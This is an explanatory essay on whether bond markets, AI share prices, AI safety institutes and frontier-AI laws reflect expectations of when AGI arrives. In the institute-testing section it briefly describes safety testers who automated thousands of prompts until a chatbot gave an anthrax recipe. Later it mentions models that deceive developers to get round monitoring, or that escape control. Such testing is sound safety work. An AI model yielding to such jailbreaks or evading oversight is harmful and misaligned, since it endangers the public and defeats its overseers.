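Inflation, wars and central banks also move interest rates, so the level of rates is a noisy guide to beliefs about AI. An event study instead measures how prices change around the dates when news comes out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

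Yields on US government bonds fell around these releases. (A bond's yield is the return it offers at its current price, so yields fall when prices rise.) The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began before the releases, possibly because some outside experts had early access.

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether Metaculus' median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the release (17 cases) or later (13 cases). Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

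Andrews and Farboodi tested in three ways whether chance could explain the pattern. The first test compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The second kept the release dates and shifted the yield series backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The third ranked the releases by how far the AGI forecast moved and checked whether yields moved in the same order. The table gives the p-values, adjusted for testing many maturities at once. Each is the chance of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields.

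| Releases | Test | Three weeks either side | Six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later AGI date | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with a later AGI date | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |
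| All 30 | Ranking | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence for an effect within three weeks of a release is fairly strong, particularly for the 17 releases that brought the AGI date forward. The evidence that the effect lasts six weeks is much weaker. With 30 releases in about 800 trading days, a typical day also falls within six weeks of more than two releases, so separating their effects requires assuming that the effects add together.

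Other news could still explain the fall in yields. GPT-4, for example, came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results after removing any single date, and the fall for the 17 releases remained after they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. At long maturities, the fall also stood out against placebo dates taken from Federal Reserve meetings and inflation reports. But removing certain combinations of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant.

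The fall in yields is puzzling because yields should rise if AGI is coming sooner and will make people rich or kill them. Andrews said in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he had thought growth expectations would rise, if there was any effect, and that he found the fall "very, very surprising".

Under the standard model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points, or 2.93 points in total. Both are hard to believe, because the first would cancel most of normal growth and the second is possible only if investors already put that chance at nearly 3% a year in 2022.

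Investors may have come to see extinction, or a world where everyone can have whatever they want, as less likely, but that alone probably doesn't explain the rise in bond prices. Neither ordinary nor inflation-protected bonds would be worth anything to their owners in either outcome, so this change in belief alone would have raised the prices of both in the same proportion, but at longer maturities ordinary bonds rose more.

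### Why good news about AI might lower yields

One explanation is that AI shifts wealth between people. Economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which the people who set the price of safe bonds gain little from AI while owners of riskier assets gain a lot. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports that growth in his model rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

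*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), an earlier paper by the same economist, found the opposite. In its model, AI takes over all labour, and households that own more capital when it arrives receive more of the income, so people compete to own capital beforehand. Bonds bring no share of that future income and must pay a high rate to attract buyers. One-year rates rise to 10–16%, against about 3% without the competition. Expectations about how AI will distribute income can evidently determine whether rates rise or fall, even if the expected date of its arrival stays the same.

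In Ricardo Caballero's model, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, gains from AI go mostly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they receive. Their demand for safe assets pushes yields down, and this can happen even while average consumption is rising.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose instead that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence is less favourable to this explanation. If investors had come to see a US default as less likely, the cost of insuring against one should have fallen around the releases, but it barely changed.

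A fourth explanation is that investors want protection from AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden improvement in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving it 25% poorer. Because households in the model are very risk-averse (γ = 4), a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them after the event as before. If there is no risk of extinction, a 1% yearly chance of such an event lowers the safe interest rate by about 2.4 percentage points. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a boom that everyone shared raised the rate by 2.2 points.

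Bond yields give some reason to think that investors care about who benefits from AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) found that long-term yields fell by about ten basis points around the releases of 24 closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, and rose by about ten around the releases of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When both kinds were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

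AGI forecasts moved in much the same way around open and closed model releases, so if the expected date of AGI drove yields, they should have moved in the same direction around both. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yield movements between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and releases that pushed it back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Possible reasons for the contrast between open and closed releases include beliefs about who will receive the gains, and extra borrowing by firms that want to run open models themselves. But in some of his tests, the rise in yields around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

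Together, the two event studies suggest that AI news moves bond yields, but they don't show that investors have adopted short timelines. Farboodi mentioned fear of job losses as one possible explanation for the falls in yields, though she had no specific evidence for it, and investors can fear job losses without expecting AGI.

### AI shares as insurance

Chow and colleagues advise against using share prices to estimate when AGI will arrive. High prices for chip makers can reflect only the futures in which people survive. Faster growth also raises interest rates, which makes future dividends worth less today. For the whole market, the ratio of price to yearly dividends is roughly 1/(*r* − *g*), where *r* is the interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. The interest rate is *r* = ρ + γ*g*, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and γ measures how quickly extra consumption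 loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, the ratio is 1/ρ whatever the growth rate. If γ is above 1, faster growth lowers the ratio.

The prices of AI companies relative to other companies are more informative, but in Chen's model they partly reflect fear. When the sudden improvement in AI comes, dividends from AI companies roughly triple while the typical household gets poorer, so households pay extra for AI shares as insurance. If the improvement has a 1% chance of happening each year, the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares is roughly double that of other shares. A constant 1% yearly chance puts the median date 69 years away, so high valuations in this model don't require short timelines.

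Chen's paper is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement, because its numbers are assumptions. AI agents also wrote all of it except the preface, where Chen warns that one proposition, about whether investors would block AI development, is incorrect as written. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around the 30 model releases.

An essay published by Citrini Research in February 2026 may have moved stock prices. Written as if from June 2028, it described companies replacing white-collar workers with AI, which reduced consumer spending and led the companies to invest in still more AI. In this scenario, output kept growing while income from work almost vanished. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, recalled that the stock market "took a dive" after the essay spread, but he said the market only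 "allegedly" responded to it and that the evidence was the timing.

That doesn't establish that the essay moved prices. Andrews and Farboodi could compare 30 releases with thousands of random dates, but this case has only one essay and one fall in share prices. The evidence would be convincing if shares in the companies the scenario threatened had fallen much further than shares in similar companies, soon after the essay spread and before other news arrived. Halperin treated the episode as a sign of how far ahead markets look, but he doubted the scenario because somebody has to receive the income from what an economy produces. If the essay did move prices, it did so without any new facts about AI, and the prospect of powerful AI arriving sooner lowered share prices.

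### Whether the valuations are a bubble

A bubble is the part of a price that expected future income can't justify. People pay it because they expect to sell to someone else for more. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) models the price as a fundamental value plus a bubble, which investors will hold only if they expect it to grow at their required return. If they require 15% a year and the bubble has a 20% chance of bursting each year, it must grow by about 44% in every year it survives (1.15 / 0.8 ≈ 1.44).

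In the model of SSI above, a company's value stays flat as long as nobody learns anything new, because *p* doesn't change. A steep rise in price therefore means either that a bubble has formed or that investors' beliefs have changed, for example because they keep moving their expected AGI dates earlier. The price alone can't show which, so to call a valuation excessive, an analyst first has to estimate what AGI would be worth and when it will come.

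Sales provide some independent evidence. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres, along with growing adoption by businesses and some evidence of higher productivity. But they also find that capital spending has risen faster than revenue in parts of the industry, and that private valuations are concentrated in a few companies. Investors also often pay for expected productivity gains that have not yet produced any cash.

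Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in private developers of AI models, speculative data centres and application companies with thin profits. Current earnings give more support to the valuations of the largest public suppliers.

Separating safe companies from risky ones is harder than it looks. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is largely other companies' capital spending, so it solidly supports Nvidia's share price only while those customers keep buying. If their spending is based on expectations about AI that turn out to be wrong, Nvidia's sales will fall too.

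A crash wouldn't prove that the expectation was wrong. Wang and Chen point to the internet companies of the late 1990s, many of which were wildly overpriced even though the internet transformed the economy. They also cite research on past industry booms, which found that a sharp run-up in prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't reliably lead to lower average returns. An investor can be right about AGI and still lose most of their money by paying too much or investing several years too early.

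## Government summits and AI safety institutes

Bond markets gave little sign that investors expected AGI soon, but governments began acting on fears about advanced AI within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By the end of 2023, Britain and the United States had each founded an institute to test the most powerful models. Officials may have acted because they expected AGI soon, or because ChatGPT had become famous and they didn't want their countries to fall behind.

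### From an open letter to an institute

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk was among the prominent supporters, according to IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce*. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Neither the letter nor the statement gave a date for AGI.

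On 24 April, between the two letters, the British government announced its first funding, £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The purpose was mostly commercial. According to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce was to develop safe and reliable uses of the technology and keep Britain "globally competitive". The law firm Akin Gump, in *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), described the plan as building "sovereign" British models to rival ChatGPT.

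Over the next two months, safety became the government's main emphasis. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. In June he chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had called in the *Financial Times* that April for a slower race to "God-like AI". In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government gave the taskforce the job of leading "vital AI safety research", while still promising to seize AI's opportunities.

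Britain could also compete on safety. In the same month, Sunak pitched the country as the home of AI safety regulation while London was bidding to become the next Silicon Valley, according to a CNBC report listed in Cliffipedia's copy of the Wikipedia article *AI Safety Institute*.

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October. A week later his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the institute would be the taskforce's permanent form. The institute took over the safety research and testing. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reports that the technology department kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI. The taskforce's funding was originally meant for building British rivals to ChatGPT, but the institute mainly tests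 American models.

The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Leaders and companies also agreed to cooperate on testing, according to the UK government. During the summit, the United States announced an AI safety institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

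### What officials said about dates

In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and said that rapid progress had surprised them. Donelan said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The launch announcement mentioned the powerful new models that companies were expected to release the following year. In his speech announcing the institute, Sunak raised the possibility that people could lose control of a superintelligence, but called it an extreme and unlikely case that nobody needed to lose sleep over yet.

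A government can justify funding a body to prevent surprise without believing in short timelines. For an official in 2023 who saw a 10% chance of a dangerous capability appearing within three years, spending £100 million on early warning would be worthwhile if the warning would avoid more than £1 billion of damage. At a 1% chance, the warning would have to avoid more than £10 billion, which is still much less than the cost of a pandemic.

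On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the EU's annual budget conference that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. Now, she said, "we expect this to happen already next year". She added, as quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, that nobody can know where innovation will lead by the end of the next budget period, so the budget will have to "respond fast". The EU plans its budget seven years at a time, and she was using the earlier date to argue for one that could be adjusted partway through.

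In November, 73 scientists from Europe and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). Their letter cites information, which the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process, that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (reprinted in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). The scientists called these "marketing statements" and warned that repeating them could help inflate a speculative bubble and weaken the Commission's ability to regulate the companies (The National, 2025).

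The scientists' objection to the forecast's source was stronger than their objection to its date. Von der Leyen's two dates are close to the median Metaculus forecasts made in 2020 and 2025 for "weakly general AI", though much earlier than those for the stricter "general AI". "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to score. But the Commission had taken its forecast from people who sell AI and the chips it runs on. Its argument also didn't depend on the forecast, because a seven-year budget that could adapt would be sensible even if human-level reasoning were ten years further off.

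The letter also asked von der Leyen to seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. One of the main purposes of Britain's institute is to give ministers that kind of evidence.

### How an institute tests a model

First, a company gives the institute access to a model, often before release, and may switch off some of the safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do. The testers then assess how dangerous the model's abilities would be without safeguards and, separately, how hard the safeguards are to get past.

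*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 *New York Times* report republished by *The Indian Express*, describes a test of the second kind. Four testers asked a chatbot for the ingredients of weaponised anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The testers pass such results to the model's developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

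The British institute gives some of its results to the security services and publishes others. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model because it feared the model's hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to the model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced it. Ministers also get advice through individual appointments. In September the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

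In 2026 the AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, tested the hacking ability of leading open-weight and closed models. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The gap between closed and freely available models limits how long ministers have to prepare. If a closed model can help hackers, its developer can block dangerous requests and ban users, but nobody can do that to a model running on a hacker's own computer. Defenders should expect a freely available model to match a closed model's abilities four to seven months after the closed model's release.

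The narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that open models have caught up in ability. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had earlier estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated the doubling time at under five months.

| | Lag of open models | Doubling time | How much longer the tasks of closed models are |
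|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | 8 months | 1.7–2.4 times |
| 2026 | 4–7 months | 5 months | 1.7–2.6 times |

The last column is a rough calculation because it combines two studies that may have used different tasks. It suggests that open models are about as far behind in ability as before, but that faster progress leaves defenders fewer months to prepare.

The result is also based on release dates. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Open models are therefore probably more than four to seven months behind the best models in existence, and the institute can measure that gap only if companies show it their unreleased models.

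### Money, staff and the power to say no

Britain's AI Safety Institute is much larger than its American counterpart. In early 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £360 million (about $480 million) by May 2026, and another £120 million announced in October | about $10 million for 2026 |
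| Staff | about 100 | fewer |
| Basis for access | voluntary agreements | voluntary agreements |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department |

People usually compare Britain's total backing of $480 million (£360 million) with a single year of US funding, $10 million. If Britain spent its money evenly over three years, it would spend about 16 times as much a year as the United States, rather than 48 times. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million, but even with that, the British total is less than 0.1% of what the five hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

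Funding did not guarantee the British institute access to new models in the autumn of 2026. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cited a September *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. But the institute had not lost all access, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

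Within five months the UK institute went from being the only foreign government body with access to Mythos to having no access to its successor, without any change in British law. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With other people's technology, he said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

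Legislatures have begun to impose legal duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but Britain's institute still depends on the companies' goodwill. This makes it hard for the institute to publish a result that would embarrass one of them. Still, it has found gaps in every model it has tested, which suggests that it hasn't been lenient with them so far.

### From safety to security

Government work on AI safety expanded in the first year after Bletchley. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and leaders at the Seoul summit in May agreed to form an international network of safety institutes. Canada, Japan, Singapore, France, India, China and Australia have formed similar bodies.

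France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the new US vice president, told the audience in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity and repeated his forecast that powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027. This was one of the clearest attempts by an AI executive to get governments to act on a specific timeline, and it came as they were losing interest in AI safety.

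Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit was to act as industry's main contact in government, test models for threats to national security, assess foreign AI, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

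By May 2026 the international network of AI safety institutes was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, published by Britain's technology department, DSIT. Australia's institute, one of the newer ones, still has "safety" in its name. India called the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and devoted much of it to using AI for development.

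The institutes' names changed more than their tests did. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped "safety" from its name, a word the new American government disliked. In 2026 it was still trying to extract anthrax recipes from AI models, and it still gives its mission as helping governments understand "the risks posed by advanced AI". Bias and free speech had never been its main work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

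On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the order argues that today's best systems have gone beyond what people used to mean by AI, and it asks officials to propose a definition. Because the new term covers every AI system the government writes about, its adoption reveals little about when officials expect AI to outperform people.

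On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the count began that day. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, under its charter, the group will consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. At its first meeting the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), on the conservative site RedState.

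That list closely matches what the British institute tests for, so some of the subject matter of "safety" has returned to Washington under another name. But Trump gave the force a different aim, to keep the United States ahead, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports. Democrats in Congress object that a task force has no lasting authority. In November the Justice Department created its own task force to stop foreign states and criminals from misusing American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

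### Britain acts on a date

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI that speeds up AI research. According to a summary by Inc. Russia (2026), the institute argued that AI progress could become much faster as early as 2027, because companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Each OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and errors those systems miss could carry over into later models.

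Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a committee of MPs. The institute remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

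This is the clearest case of a government planning around an expected date. Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. But the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and if AI research accelerates that year, the agreement would come after much of the development it is meant to govern. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait that long, so the institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami.

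The institute's evidence has the same weakness as von der Leyen's, because much of it comes from the companies' own measurements, as the letter acknowledges. Unlike the Commission, the institute has three years of its own test results to compare with them. It also says that shortages of computing power and new data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

Burnham had cyberattacks to consider as well as the date. The week before, a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline. Britain's cyber security agency had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The institute's extra £120 million came on 24 October, before forecasts shortened sharply in November and before the letter. Two days earlier, governments and companies had shut down websites because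 AI had found serious flaws in the programming language PHP.

### What created the institutes

The British and American governments both took "safety" out of their AI safety institutes' names between GPT-4's release in 2023 and August 2025. Over the same period, the Metaculus median forecast for weakly general AI went from nearly three years away to about 20 months away. If expectations of early AGI had created the institutes, governments should have cooled towards safety only when AGI seemed to be getting further away.

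ChatGPT's popularity and national rivalry explain the timing better. If they were the causes, official aims would follow politics, shifting towards growth and security as the novelty wore off or new leaders took office, and alarm would return after visible incidents. Britain set up its taskforce in response to ChatGPT, the American institute was renamed within five months of Trump's return to office, and both governments turned back to AI's dangers in the autumn of 2026 after a run of hacking incidents.

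But the popularity of chatbots alone doesn't explain what the institutes test. A famous chatbot gives a government reason to worry about false answers, privacy and jobs, but much less reason to look for anthrax recipes or for models that escape human control. Those tests came from people who already took extreme outcomes seriously, such as Hogarth. Paul Christiano, the US institute's first head of AI safety, had long been concerned with AI takeover. In November 2026 he saw a potential takeover within six to 12 months and called for a pause, according to thezvi. The beliefs of people like Hogarth and Christiano probably shaped the institutes more than those of the ministers who funded them.

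The American turn away from safety is also weaker evidence against short timelines than it first appears. A government that expects AGI soon may, like a company, speed up instead of slowing down, and Clayton said something close to this. His reasoning would fit both a president who expects superintelligence in 2028 and one who only wants to beat China. Telling them apart would require a case where Washington's plans changed when forecasts changed and nothing else did. So far, changes in forecasts have always coincided with incidents, elections and new models.

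Some politicians think governments should act regardless of when AGI is expected. In September 2026 Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence. He noted that opinions ranged from warnings about the end of humanity to dismissals of "marketing hype" before the companies sold their shares, and wrote that "either way, governments must now step in". Someone who reasons this way would have set up the same AI safety institute in 2023 whether the median forecast for AGI was 2030 or 2060, though perhaps not with the same urgency.

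## Laws for frontier models expected within a few years

Britain's AI Security Institute can test only models that companies have already built. Legislators have a harder task because a law passed this year will mostly apply to models that nobody has trained yet, and the evidence for it comes from weaker ones. They don't know which dangerous ability will appear first, when, or in whose model. If they write the law around one specific danger, it may not cover the one that emerges, but vague wording would make it hard to enforce.

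California's legislators acknowledged this uncertainty in SB 53, the first American state law on the safety of frontier models. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they express concern that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". They want companies to report serious incidents so that the state can respond if "advanced capabilities emerge". They add that smaller companies' models may one day be just as dangerous, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New York's legislators repeated the first two statements almost word for word in the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

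Neither legislature gave a date. A legislator who thought AGI was 40 years away could have voted for every finding if they thought dangerous models might come earlier. The argument for acting quickly was based on the speed of AI progress. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a supporter of an expert report on AI policy as saying that rapid advances meant policymakers "must act with haste".

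### Six attempts compared

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is the oldest of the six measures in the table below. President Biden signed it in October 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, President Trump revoked it 15 months later. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a milder successor.

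The thresholds count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| | Applies to models above | Main duties | Largest penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" rules | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
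| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data) | Tell the government about training plans and safety tests | None in the order | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly audit | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat violations | Never in force |
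| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million of yearly revenue | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | From January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |
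| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

The three state laws follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight.

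Their fines are far smaller than Europe's. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, Europe's 3% is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine fixed in dollars also deters less as timelines shorten, because a company that thinks a month's delay could make it lose the race to AGI has little reason to slow down to avoid a $1 million fine.

### What a compute threshold catches

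A company can't know what a model will be able to do before training it, but it does know how much computing power it has set aside. According to Pinsent Masons, the EU's legislators relied on this, noting that training takes a lot of planning, so developers should know in advance that a model will cross the compute threshold. The state laws go further and cover a developer that has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold.

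If the compute used for leading models grows fivefold a year, roughly its recent pace, growing from *C* to a threshold *T* takes ln(*T*/*C*)/ln 5 years. A company at the frontier would therefore come under the European rules, which start at 10^25 FLOP, about 17 months before the American ones, which start at 10^26.

Better algorithms complicate this because they let a company reach the same ability with less compute. The table assumes they cut the compute needed by two thirds each year.

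| Years after the first model at 10^26 | Compute of the leading model | Compute needed to match the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years, the American threshold still covers a company far behind the frontier, with 1/125 of the leader's compute, if its revenue exceeds $500 million. But a new model as capable as the one that first worried legislators is exempt even in Europe. No single threshold fixes both problems, because raising it exempts more of the dangerous models along with the companies that have fallen behind, and lowering it does the reverse.

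Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what legislators fear. It should rise with the frontier if they fear unknown abilities in the newest models, but fall if they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, that takes less and less compute to reach. The EU's rules contain both ideas. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the "state of the art", for example because of better algorithms or hardware. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, which suggests a rising threshold.

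The EU also treats compute as an initial indicator of systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer can argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, but must show this from the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users or access to powerful tools. The American state laws have neither provision, so a model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP is exempt whatever it can do.

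The revenue threshold, which is meant to spare small companies, also has a gap. It works if powerful AI comes from companies that already sell a lot of weaker AI, but Safe Superintelligence, the start-up discussed earlier, had planned to sell nothing until it built superintelligence. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP with revenue still under $500 million, California would require it to report critical incidents, but not to publish a safety framework or send the state its assessments of risk from internal use. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the company couldn't be fined under it even for hiding an incident.

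### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it decides whether a capability could be catastrophic, how it will reduce the risk, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself. The law doesn't list the capabilities that are too dangerous to release, but the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

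This suits a legislature that can't predict the dangers, because a company that discovers a new one can change its framework and publish the change, with its reasons, within 30 days. But the company can also loosen its framework in the same way, and the act sets no minimum standard. A company worried about a rival could lawfully weaken its rules just as AGI came close, when they would matter most.

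The duty to report critical incidents is supposed to give early warning, but a company has to report three of the four kinds of incident only after harm has occurred. It must report the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the loss of control of a model only if this leads to death or injury. The third kind is damage from a catastrophe. Even if no harm has occurred, the company must report a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

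Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Many people with short timelines expect the most capable models to spend months speeding up research inside a company before anyone else can use them. If that happens, the summaries could give earlier warning than incident reports. But the summaries are confidential, and the companies carry out the assessments themselves.

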